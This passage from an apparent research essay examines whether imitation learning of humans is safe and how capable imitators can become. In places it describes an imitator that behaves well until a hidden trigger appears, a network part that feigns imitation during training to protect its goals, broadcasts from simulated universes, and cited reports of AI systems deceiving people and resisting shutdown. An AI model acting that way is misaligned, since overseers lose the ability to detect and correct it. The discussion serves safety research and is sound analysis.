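The only exception is harm that bypasses the program's chosen actions, such as a calculation that disturbs the hardware it runs on. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely. Engineers build computers so that normal calculations don't have such effects, and a part of the program that had never observed such an effect would have no reason to look for one.

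Training and testing measure only average accuracy on the histories that come up. Suppose a program copies the nurse exactly unless a certain code appears in a patient's chart. If the hospital doesn't start using that code until after testing, the tests can't detect the problem.

The basic argument therefore holds only if the imitator is accurate in situations where it could take control, not just on average. No record of human behaviour contains such situations. Ordinary errors also grow in new situations, but they don't serve a goal. Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, three of which give reasons why a program might match the record and then depart from it to pursue a goal.

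### A broadcast from another universe

Christiano proposed the strangest of these objections in 2016, and thinks only that it may be correct for the advanced AI that people end up building. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that favours short programs. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu's post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that simple laws can give rise to agents with preferences, who gradually control more of their universe. Such a program also needs a rule for where in that universe to read its output, and the agents might guess the location.

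They can't observe the nurse, but they could then simulate many worlds in which someone relies on a predictor, and use that place to broadcast data from one chosen at random. In a few cases the data would match the record of her behaviour exactly. A program that simulates these agents would then predict her correctly and keep its weight. At a critical moment, the agents would broadcast an action that serves their own interests, such as a step towards building an AI that works for them. The imitator would carry it out because it predicts that the nurse would.

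Cohen and Hutter reject the claim that this explanation is simple enough to matter. They compare two accounts of the data:

- The data come from a random world that is important and open to exploitation.
- Intelligent beings chose a random world that is important and open to exploitation, and are temporarily broadcasting data from it.

Both accounts must also specify which world the nurse's record comes from and where in that world it is found. The second must specify the beings and their scheme as well. If that makes the second account 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first, which involves no betrayal. Cohen and Hutter add that if the second account were simpler, we should believe that something similar explains our own experiences.

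The best reply is that the second account may not have to describe the beings or their scheme. They could evolve from simple laws, and they would pick out important worlds because those are the ones they want to influence. The first account has to define "important" directly. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why this could matter. The ideal predictor has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer or that its data come from an intelligent being's sensors. Its prior also allows for data from the inside of a star, so it needs extra bits to single out a place where someone is making decisions. If a universe full of intelligent life supplies that information in 20 fewer bits than a definition does, the second account gets about a million times the weight of the first.

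The post's author came to take the argument more seriously, but still guesses that the ideal predictor is probably not malign in practice. The argument requires the other universe to be simple and to produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes many bits. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival broadcasters.

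A real learner also has limited computing power. One commenter on the post noted that a time limit would usually exclude a full simulation of our own universe. It would presumably also exclude a simulation in which a civilization evolves. But another commenter worried that the search could find a more efficient learner that has goals of its own.

Good prediction on average would not prevent a betrayal. If the true model of the nurse takes 1,000 bits to write down, the ideal predictor's expected total loss over its lifetime is at most 1,000 bits more than that model's. If she is certain to do one thing at a crucial moment and the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand, that adds only about 10 bits of loss, so the limit allows around 100 such failures. As the second commenter pointed out, a predictor with goals can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction.

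The imitator that calls the nurse when its models disagree has a better defence. As long as the true model of her stays in its top set, a broadcast that predicts something different can only make the imitator ask for help, and her answer then counts against the broadcast. But the designer would have to choose an α small enough to keep the true model in that set. If the broadcasters had a million times the weight of the true model, α would have to be below about one in a million.

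### A planner without limits

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises an objection that doesn't depend on other universes. Krueger argues that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity should learn to approximate how people make decisions, including how they plan. The approximation will be inexact, so the imitator may contain a planning process that differs from the human one in a dangerous way. For example, the person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit.

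Cohen and Hutter answer a more specific version of this concern. The concern is that "achieve X optimally" is often simpler to describe than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator may explain some recorded actions as optimal. In a similar situation, it would then pursue X optimally, which typically involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources for X.

They reject two steps of this argument. First, they deny that human actions look optimal in the relevant sense. Someone might spend hours perfecting the wording of a paper, but they don't first try to take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. Second, they doubt that the imitator would act optimally even if some recorded actions did look optimal. A predictor has to explain the whole record, and a model in which people act like people except in a few special contexts is more complicated than one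 without the exceptions.

They also don't think an imitator would switch from the human explanation to the optimal one just because the two are similar. Training scores each explanation on its own predictions, so if a small change to a model would make it more accurate, an advanced learner will probably make the change.

Suppose the nurse plans only to the end of her shift, and a model of her without this limit is ten bits shorter. Before any evidence, the shorter model gets 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the weight of the correct one. Suppose also that each time she goes home with paperwork unfinished, her decision is twice as likely under the correct model. After ten such evenings the two models are equally likely, and after another ten the correct one is about a thousand times as likely as the other. Human records contain much evidence that people are not relentless optimizers, which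 supports Cohen and Hutter.

But the record can correct a wrong model only where its predictions differ from those of the right one. Krueger's other example is a person with a bounded utility function, for whom extra gains eventually stop mattering. A bounded and an unbounded model of the nurse might agree about everything from unfinished paperwork to running a hospital, and differ only about what she would do with a chance to control a country. Her record would then not show which is right, and the simpler one would keep its advantage. This seems to be the strongest form of Krueger's concern, though it requires the unbounded model to behave like an ordinary nurse in every situation she has faced.

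A comment on *Imitation learning considered unsafe* suggests using a second program, a discriminator, to tell the imitator from the person. If the discriminator could see the imitator's internal states, it might detect a plan that the person would never make, since detecting such a plan should be no harder than devising it. Krueger replied that an ideal discriminator was unlikely to be ready in time, and that the concern was about the systems people might actually build. Krueger was also very uncertain how serious the problem is. Small mistakes might be harmless, and designers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

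### A part that only appears to imitate

The last of the three objections concerns neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. For each recorded action, training changes the parameters slightly to make that action more probable. Each change is called a gradient update. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network trained by gradient updates could become deceptive. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 examples involved agents trained by rewards, and they adapt the argument to imitation.

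Two different networks could fit the nurse's records equally well, so accuracy on the records can't distinguish them. One simulates what she might do and gives the corresponding probabilities. The other contains a goal-directed part that controls the network's output. This part believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training determine how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates her during training, so that the updates don't change its goals, and pursues those goals afterwards.

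Cohen and Hutter first reject the claim that such beliefs would arise naturally. Training favours a part of the network only for helping to produce accurate predictions. To help, that part needs to model a calculation that ends when the network gives its answer. It never observes the network changing the outside world, and it need not represent itself as something that survives from one update to the next. Beliefs about its own future influence would add complexity.

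They also doubt that the goal-directed part could protect itself from training. The network must contain another part that predicts the nurse, and during training the goal-directed part only approves those predictions. A constant "yes" would work equally well, and the goal-directed part's parameters would be more useful for improving the predictions, so training should gradually repurpose them. The goal-directed part can't prevent this, because approving is its only safe choice, and a single choice gives it almost no control over how a large set of parameters changes.

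If both parts share the same parameters, the process is less clear. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to recognize subjects in pictures and artists in audio recordings. If its training continues with only pictures, it will get worse at recognizing artists. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design.

Both points have reasonable replies. People write a lot about how companies train and use AI, so learning these facts would help a network predict text. It would still have to apply them to itself, but that may be a small step for a capable network. The second point, about self-protection, assumes continuing pressure on the goal-directed part, which may not last. Once the network matches the nurse's probabilities on the training data, the updates average to zero for every parameter, including those of the goal-directed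 part. Random drift or a penalty on complexity might still gradually remove that part, but removing it would no longer improve predictions on the training data.

The inductive biases of training determine which of the two networks it would find. These biases are the kinds of solution training tends to reach when several fit the data equally well. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* quotes a passage saying that researchers do not understand them very well. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think that a deceptive part is unlikely in a pure imitator, but they can't rule it out without knowing more about the biases.

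### The remaining objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a predictor must choose what to think about, and that the part making this choice might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to model effects outside its own calculation. Gwern Branwen suggested in 2022 that an imitator might come to believe it is in a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author could write a takeover plan that works. Yudkowsky added in 2023 that simulating human planning requires an ability to plan, but they answer that a plan inside a simulation has no effect unless something carries it out.

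### Evidence from text predictors

A recent experiment bears on part of Branwen's fictional scenario. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters to predict text containing different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models' behaviour notably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training to turn the text predictors into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

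A text predictor copies the characters people write about as well as the writers. If the text describes an AI, the most accurate continuation may be what people expect an AI to do, and fictional AIs have often tried to take over the world. The fact that no human has taken over the world is therefore less reassuring, which leaves a gap in the basic argument. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen still helps, since a model that can only write what people write doesn't have a working plan for doing so.

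The experiment does not show that the models contained hidden goals. The models could have produced these results by accurately predicting their training text, which developers can change. A part of a model that only pretended to imitate might also do well on such tests.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback makes this worse, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. Cohen is a coauthor, and the two positions are compatible, since a model could copy a human desire to survive without causing extinction.

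Bengio and colleagues also cite growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, resist being shut down and notice when someone is testing them. But much of it comes from systems such as Claude 4, which had further training after learning to predict text, so it is weak evidence about pure imitators.

One proposal is to train a predictor without rewarding it for influencing events. Its designers would keep its answers to users out of the training data and ignore the effects of those answers when selecting later versions. This addresses goals that arise from rewarding a model for its influence, but a designer would still need evidence that such goals had not arisen in some other way.

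### Harms that a faithful copy would share

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion covers only extinction. People lie, make mistakes, steal, and seize power in companies and countries, and a faithful copy of a person would do these things as often as the person would in the same situations. If the nurse would falsify a chart to hide an error once in a thousand shifts, so would her copy. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* adds that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them may not be either.

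Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitators differently from AI agents that plan over the long term, so that burdensome rules for safer systems don't delay restrictions on the dangerous ones. That makes sense for the risk of extinction, but a hospital that uses an imitator would still need at least the safeguards against fraud and abuse that it has for its staff. The argument also doesn't cover agents that optimize a score while staying close to a learned imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that such agents can behave very differently from a person.

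Running many copies makes rare misconduct common. Suppose the nurse would seriously abuse her position once in a million working days, or about once in 110 careers. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 days of work every day, so one of them would seriously abuse its position every ten days on average. That would be a serious problem if the copies controlled a ward's medicines, and it could be a catastrophe if they controlled a country's electricity supply.

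Copies may also fail together. A coup needs many people to cooperate, and one protection against it is that different people refuse for different reasons. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the nurse would join one. If that is because her decision is partly random, about ten of the thousand copies would join. But if it is because we are unsure of her character, there is a 1 per cent chance that all thousand would. Copying a thousand different people would make it much less likely that all of them would join.

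Her record is also weak evidence of how she would use great power. In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter thought very few people would want to acquire 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, while the other would be surprised if fewer than a tenth would, given the ability. The first also expected many imitators to limit one another's power, and good copies to gain influence gradually, as people usually do. These limits would be weaker if most of the imitators were copies of the same person, because they would have the same interests and reasons to trust one another.

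Speed creates another difficulty, because a copy that runs continuously at 100 times human speed would go through a century of experience in a year. Nobody has a record of what a person does after a hundred years of continuous work, so there is nothing to check the copy against. Designers could restart the copies regularly, so that none has a longer history than the people in the records. But a team of copies could still build up plans and influence over many restarts if each one left notes for the next.

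## How capable can an imitator of humans become?

An exact copy of the nurse acts with the same probabilities as she does, so on average its decisions are as good as hers. Training can bring an imitator up to this level but not beyond it, because any improvement on her counts as an error under the imitation objective.

An imitator may still contain knowledge that it doesn't use. Suppose the nurse's charts include the results of blood tests as well as her decisions. A model that predicts everything in the charts learns to forecast the tests, perhaps better than she can. But to imitate her, it has to predict what she would decide based on her own forecasts, even if they are worse, and then do that.

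### Speed, copies and quality

A copy of a person can run faster than the person, without rest, and in many instances at once. If a person works 1,800 hours a year, a copy that runs continuously at 100 times human speed does about 490 years of that person's work in one year. Writers on AI distinguish speed superintelligence, which does what people can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which makes better decisions than people could make in any amount of time.

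An imitator can make slightly better decisions than the person it copies by avoiding fatigue. Suppose the nurse gets 1 per cent of her decisions wrong at the start of a shift and 3 per cent wrong after twelve hours. An exact copy would get worse in the same way if its history showed a twelve-hour shift, but a designer can keep its error rate near 1 per cent by restarting it every hour.

Many copies can also achieve what one person rarely does, provided someone can check the results. Suppose a mathematician has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem in a week. If 100 copies try independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a program can check which proof is correct. Researchers who test language models use the term pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A hundred care plans for a patient are less useful, because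 someone has to judge which is best. Even with a perfect checker, a million copies would probably fail at a task with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt.

### Averaging out people's mistakes

Language models learn from many people, and a model of a group can do better than any member of the group. Suppose every nurse in a hospital chooses the right dose 60 per cent of the time and each of four wrong doses 10 per cent of the time. An exact imitator of the nurses would be wrong as often as they are, but an imitator that always chose the most probable dose would be right every time.

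Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below some limit. A setting called temperature controlled how the model chose moves. At temperature 1, it sampled from its predicted probabilities, as an exact imitator would. Near temperature 0, it almost always played the most probable move. They then rated the models in games against the chess program Stockfish.

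| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating near temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no higher than the players' |

These gains are large, since a player rated 1500 should take about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1000. At temperature 1, the models did not surpass the players they imitated. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can't outperform the best player if all the players face the same situations and contribute equally to the data, because it then gets the group's average result.

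Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 probably failed to improve because those players were too alike. In common positions, players' moves varied less each time the researchers raised the rating limit. Averaging removes only the mistakes that people make independently. If 60 per cent of nurses share a misconception about a drug's dose, an imitator that always chooses the most probable dose will be wrong every time.

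Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, because the same correct answers recurred while the errors varied.

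They also describe ways an imitator can surpass individuals without averaging. Suppose a nurse answers 90 per cent of nursing questions correctly and 50 per cent of pharmacy questions, while a pharmacist does the reverse. Each gets 70 per cent of an evenly mixed test right. If they write only about their own fields, a model that imitates their writing exactly gets 90 per cent right. This works only if people write more about subjects they understand.

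A model might also combine facts known to different people. If a nurse knows which plant a remedy contains, and a pharmacist knows that this plant thins the blood, a model trained on both could give a warning that neither could give alone. To do this, it has to learn each fact separately and a general way of combining them, rather than memorize particular answers.

An imitator of many people can therefore exceed any one of them, but these methods all start from knowledge that somebody already had. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not.

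Always choosing the most probable action gives up the safety argument that relies on matching people's probabilities. If each of 40 moves has probability 0.6, people play that exact sequence about once in 750 million games, while the low-temperature model plays it every time. This is less worrying than maximizing a score, because the model chooses what people commonly do over what looks good. But it can commit a common fault every time. If nurses skip a routine check 60 per cent of the time, the model always skips it.

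### Can an imitator learn the way a person does?

Some problems take years of study, and ten thousand copies that each study for nine hours are no substitute for one person who studies for ten years. A single faster copy might be able to replace that person, since at 100 times human speed ten years pass in about five weeks. But the copy would have to keep learning throughout that time, as the person would.

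Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks imitation can capture a snapshot of what a person knows, but doubts it can capture how the person works out new things over months. He raised this objection in 2025 to Cole Wyeth's proposal to use imitation to copy a person who takes advice from a slightly smarter AI. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should also learn.

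Byrnes proposed a test case based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to search ahead, then adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, based on the results. In the test case, AlphaZero's chess training stops at a rating of 2,500, which is grandmaster level, and a second network trains on a complete record of its improvement from beginner to that point. Could the second network, with its weights now frozen, improve itself to 3,500? A player at that level would take about 99.7 per cent of the points against one rated 2,500.

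Byrnes was confident that it could not. He agreed that AlphaZero's play at any one stage is easy to copy. Its improvement is harder to copy because AlphaZero improves by changing its weights over millions of games. The imitator would have to reproduce the effects of those changes without changing its own weights.

Gwern Branwen thought Byrnes overrated the difficulty of putting search inside a language model, and sketched a method for Go. The model can write down a position, with an estimate of how good each move is, in a few hundred tokens. If the model can take in 200,000 tokens of text at once (its context window), it has room for 200 such positions. It could write out its 14 most promising moves and 14 continuations of each, then use the results to correct its original estimates. Training on the corrected estimates would improve its judgement, and it could repeat the process indefinitely.

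Byrnes mostly agreed with this, but it did not meet the conditions of his test because the model's weights change as it plays. He argued that some process has to update the weights, whether or not it uses search.

Wyeth at first called the AlphaZero claim "certainly false", but had read it as a claim about existing methods. Wyeth expected future imitation learners to succeed if they could use AlphaZero's game simulator and play about as many games as it did. The two therefore disagree mainly about which algorithms are possible.

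The answer also affects safety. Byrnes argued that if designers attach a separate learning method to an imitator, arguments for the safety of pure imitation no longer apply. In his example, a Pac-Man program that first copies players who are kind to the ghosts, and then learns to maximize its score, would soon stop being kind. Wyeth wanted to avoid this by training only for imitation, with better algorithms that copy people over longer periods, including how they learn.

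In a March 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes granted that an ideal learner could copy a learning process, because its hypotheses include every computable process. A real transformer's hypotheses include only what a network with frozen weights can do. This is a form of the realizability problem, because the true process, a person who changes over the years, is not among those hypotheses.

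To illustrate the difficulty, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because each idea depends on earlier ones, and a network with frozen weights has to make sense of them all again for every token it produces. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do per token.

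One commenter replied that the model could write notes to make the ideas easier to use later, and that further training might teach it to write good notes. Another attributed the limit to transformers, not imitation, since a network with a lasting internal state could in principle carry out a long learning process. Wyeth accepted that an imitator would need a strong learning algorithm of its own before it could copy someone else's. Byrnes agreed that imitation could in principle find the human learning algorithm if designers could write down a family of algorithms that included it.

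Byrnes describes an experiment that would settle part of the dispute. Researchers would record a reinforcement learning program practising a game, but end the recording well before the program stopped improving. They would train an imitator on this record, freeze its weights and let it continue playing. If the imitator's scores kept rising past everything in the record, as the original program's would, it would have copied some of the learning process.

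A commenter thought an earlier paper had already shown this, but later agreed that the imitator had probably seen the original program's later, better play. Byrnes compared the imitator to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent and then beats it on their own second try, having learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn.

To pass, the imitator would have to keep improving with practice. A modest rise above the record would prove little, because the chess model trained on players rated up to 1000 gained at least 450 points simply by averaging out errors. A failure would count against today's transformers but would not refute Wyeth, who is relying on better algorithms. To test the same thing with people, researchers could record someone's first six months in a new field, let the imitator continue alone, and compare it with the person after another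 six months.

Byrnes seems right that today's transformers, with frozen weights, are a poor substitute for years of learning. Wyeth also seems right that the imitation objective doesn't rule out better substitutes. If Byrnes is right about future systems too, a copy could do 490 years of work in a year without gaining the skill that a person gains in five years.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

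Developers of language models already go beyond imitation. They train a base model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or selects answers the base model already gave occasionally. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points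 at 128 attempts.

A trained model can do better than its base model with one attempt per problem but worse with many. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent but reduces the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

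Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems to check that the base models weren't guessing. Most of these problems had at least one correctly reasoned solution. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve. Such training is a form of imitation, so imitation can add abilities when the demonstrator has them.

The narrowing still appears in recent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

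Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices responsible for the gain, using 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had a base model write solutions, but wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token instead. They replaced about 4 per cent of tokens this way.

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within sixteen attempts |
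|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |

The few borrowed tokens recovered about 90 per cent of the gain from a single attempt. Making the base model's more probable solutions even more probable gave no consistent gain on these problems, so reinforcement learning did more here than that. But the base model could write nearly all of a better solution with help at a few points.

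Critics of Yue and colleagues have looked for tasks that a base model never solves. If every attempt fails, ordinary training with verifiable rewards has no success to reinforce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gets around this by first giving the model's programs partial credit for each test they pass. After this warm-up, the model trained for about 450 steps with a success rate below 1 per cent, then suddenly found a method that solved nearly all the problems of that type. This is good evidence that the model gained what is, for practical purposes, a new ability, though the designers had to supply a useful partial score.

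The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained base model improved its results both with one attempt and with 32. When the researchers first trained the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable at what it could already do. In its review of earlier work, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes another possibility, that models learn separate skills from demonstrations and then learn to combine them through reinforcement learning.

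Reinforcement learning can add more to a model's abilities when the task involves using tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model solved 77 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert solutions to the problems used for reinforcement learning solved only 73.

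The gain over the base model is small, with five questions gained and one lost. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two trained versions. Of the ten questions that only one of them solved, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved nine, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time. However, the researchers constructed the expert solutions from notes on which passages held the answers, and used only 200 of them, so the result is weak evidence about imitating people on a large scale.

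*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in an agent that searches for information. After training, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed sixteen times. But sixteen failures don't show that the base model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of failing sixteen times in a row.

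*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raises the share of problems a model solves within 256 attempts by adding guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit. The guidance adds outside knowledge, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. This fits the evidence better than the view that reinforcement learning does only one or the other. The boundary between selection and new behaviour isn't sharp, because a base model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually solve the problems.

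Even if reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the base model could already produce, it isn't necessarily safe. A quantilizer limits how much more probable an action can become. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can turn a solution that the base model would produce once in a million attempts into the usual one.

### What would imitation alone give up?

The clearest superhuman results in games did not come from imitating people. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. As Byrnes points out, if nobody had ever played Go, an imitator would have had nothing to copy, but AlphaZero could still have learned the game.

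Language models now produce superhuman results too, and prediction plays a much larger part in their training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, compares OpenAI's models by log-perplexity, the imitation objective with its sign reversed and averaged over tokens, so lower values mean better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

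Prediction also shows no sign of having stopped improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The measurements are on OpenAI's own code, so progress on other kinds of text may differ.

This suggests that imitation can supply much of what a superhuman system needs, but it doesn't show that imitation alone would be enough. Yue and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning as the key driver of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A better predictor also gives reinforcement learning better solutions to select from, so a link between prediction and mathematical success doesn't show how much of that success comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. A fairer test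 would give the base model a proof checker, the same open problems as the model trained with reinforcement learning, and as much computing power as that model used.

On the AIME problems, a developer could get part of the benefit of reinforcement learning by sampling several answers from the base model and checking them. The base model solved 30 per cent of the problems with sixteen attempts, while the trained model solved 19.3 per cent with one attempt and 40 per cent with sixteen. Choosing among sixteen samples makes any one answer at most sixteen times as probable as it was under the base model, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks, but it takes sixteen times as many samples as a single attempt.

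Long tasks take the base model many more attempts. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the trained model completes the task 36 per cent of the time. A developer could instead check the base model's work after every step, but would need a reliable test for each one. The limits on how much more probable selection can make each action would also multiply across the twenty steps, leaving a much looser limit for the whole task.

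Such a restriction limits an imitator least in work that people already do well, since it can do more of that work, and faster. It probably limits discovery most. A model of the physicists of 1900 could combine their knowledge and correct many of their individual mistakes, but if Byrnes is right, it would not go on to develop quantum mechanics.

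## Do attempts to exceed human ability bring the pointers problem back?

Kosoy thinks safe imitation would not be enough. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said a program that does nothing is also safe, but people will need AI systems that can defend them against dangerous ones. Such systems would have to model the world and make long-term plans better than any human. She doubts that a model trained to imitate people can become that capable and still do what people want.

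Several designs are meant to produce more than human ability from human behaviour or judgement. The tests from the opening section apply to them too, so we should look for human latent variables in the objective, the safety argument and the agent's behaviour in new situations.

### A person with a team of copies

Christiano's own way of going beyond imitation is iterated amplification, which repeats two steps:

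- Amplification. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an imitator.
- Distillation. A new imitator learns to give the team's answers by itself.

The person then takes on harder questions with copies of the new imitator.

Suppose the nurse has to plan care for a patient with a complicated history. She asks ten copies of herself one question each, such as which of his drugs interact or what his past operations suggest about bleeding, then writes a plan based on their answers. The next imitator learns to write such plans on its own. When she consults ten copies of that imitator, each answer represents the work of 11 nurses, so her plan represents the work of 111. By the sixth round, her plan represents the work of more than a million.

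In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski lists this approach as one of several ways to specify amplified values, meaning what people would conclude if they could evaluate their options better. The amplified answer is the one a person would give with help from other people amplified in the same way. The training method is meant to approximate that ideal.

Each imitator learns from recorded questions and answers, so the objective includes no latent variables. By doing the extra work, the team can reach conclusions that no single nurse could. For example, the copies can find clues to which quiet patients are in pain, even when those clues are scattered through charts too long for one nurse to read. But if the charts contain no clues, even a million copies can't tell who is in pain unless they think of something new to measure.

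There is less reason to trust the team than to trust one copy. A copy that acts as the nurse does is as safe as she is, but no nurse has ever acted like a million nurses passing one another notes, so her record is little evidence of how such a team would behave. To trust the team, people would have to believe that its judgement improves on hers, in the sense that it better tracks what she cares about. Iterated amplification defines the improved judgement as whatever the ideal team would conclude. That definition is clear, but she might still be right to reject the conclusion.

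Copying errors can also add up. Suppose each imitator departs from what it copies 1 per cent of the time, and one wrong answer is enough to spoil a plan. A team with ten copies of the first imitator then goes wrong up to 10 per cent of the time, and the imitator of that team up to 11 per cent. If the next imitator copies a team with ten copies of the second, its limit is 111 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The nurse can compare several copies' answers to the same question, but copies of one imitator share any mistake it learned.

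Her values are partly protected because she still leads every team. If the copies start to care less about quiet patients, she may notice this in their answers and correct the plan. But by the sixth round, she is reading ten summaries of an enormous amount of work, and she can correct only what she can see in them.

Whether the team of copies tracks what people value or only what they can check depends partly on how the user works with it. If the copies work through a question and report the result, nothing in the process searches for answers that look good. If they write thousands of plans and the user picks the most convincing one, misleading plans have an advantage. Demski mentions Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that every terrible plan has an objection that someone could put into words and that would make a person reject the plan. If that is true, a team could protect the user by looking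 for objections. But the team might not find the objection, or the user might not be able to verify it. For example, it would be hard to confirm the objection that a patient is in pain and can't show it.

Some work is much easier to check. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that AI agents looking for ways to reduce deception in a model found a method that worked better than the ideas of experienced researchers. The people running the study could check this with safety benchmarks, a separate audit based on longer conversations, and a larger model on which to retest the method. It is hard to think of equivalent tests for whether a hospital's plans serve what its patients care about.

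Distribution shift affects the team from the start, because its copies get narrow written questions that nobody asks on a ward. If the imitator has learned to predict the nurse's behavior from patients' grimaces instead of from her beliefs about their pain, every copy will give the same bad advice about the patient with the bandaged face.

### Advice from a slightly smarter machine

Wyeth considered iterated amplification highly unstable. His 2025 proposal, which he developed with Demski, is called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. It gets its extra ability from an advisor that designers produce by ordinary AI training, instead of from many copies of one person:

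1. The designers choose a principal, a person whose values they are willing to see the AI act on.
2. They train an advisor that is slightly smarter than the principal.
3. The principal consults the advisor under a protocol, a set of rules about which advice to request and when to act on it. The rules should ensure that advice never harms the principal on average.
4. An imitator learns from a record of what the principal and advisor do together.
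5. The imitator becomes the new principal and gets a smarter advisor.

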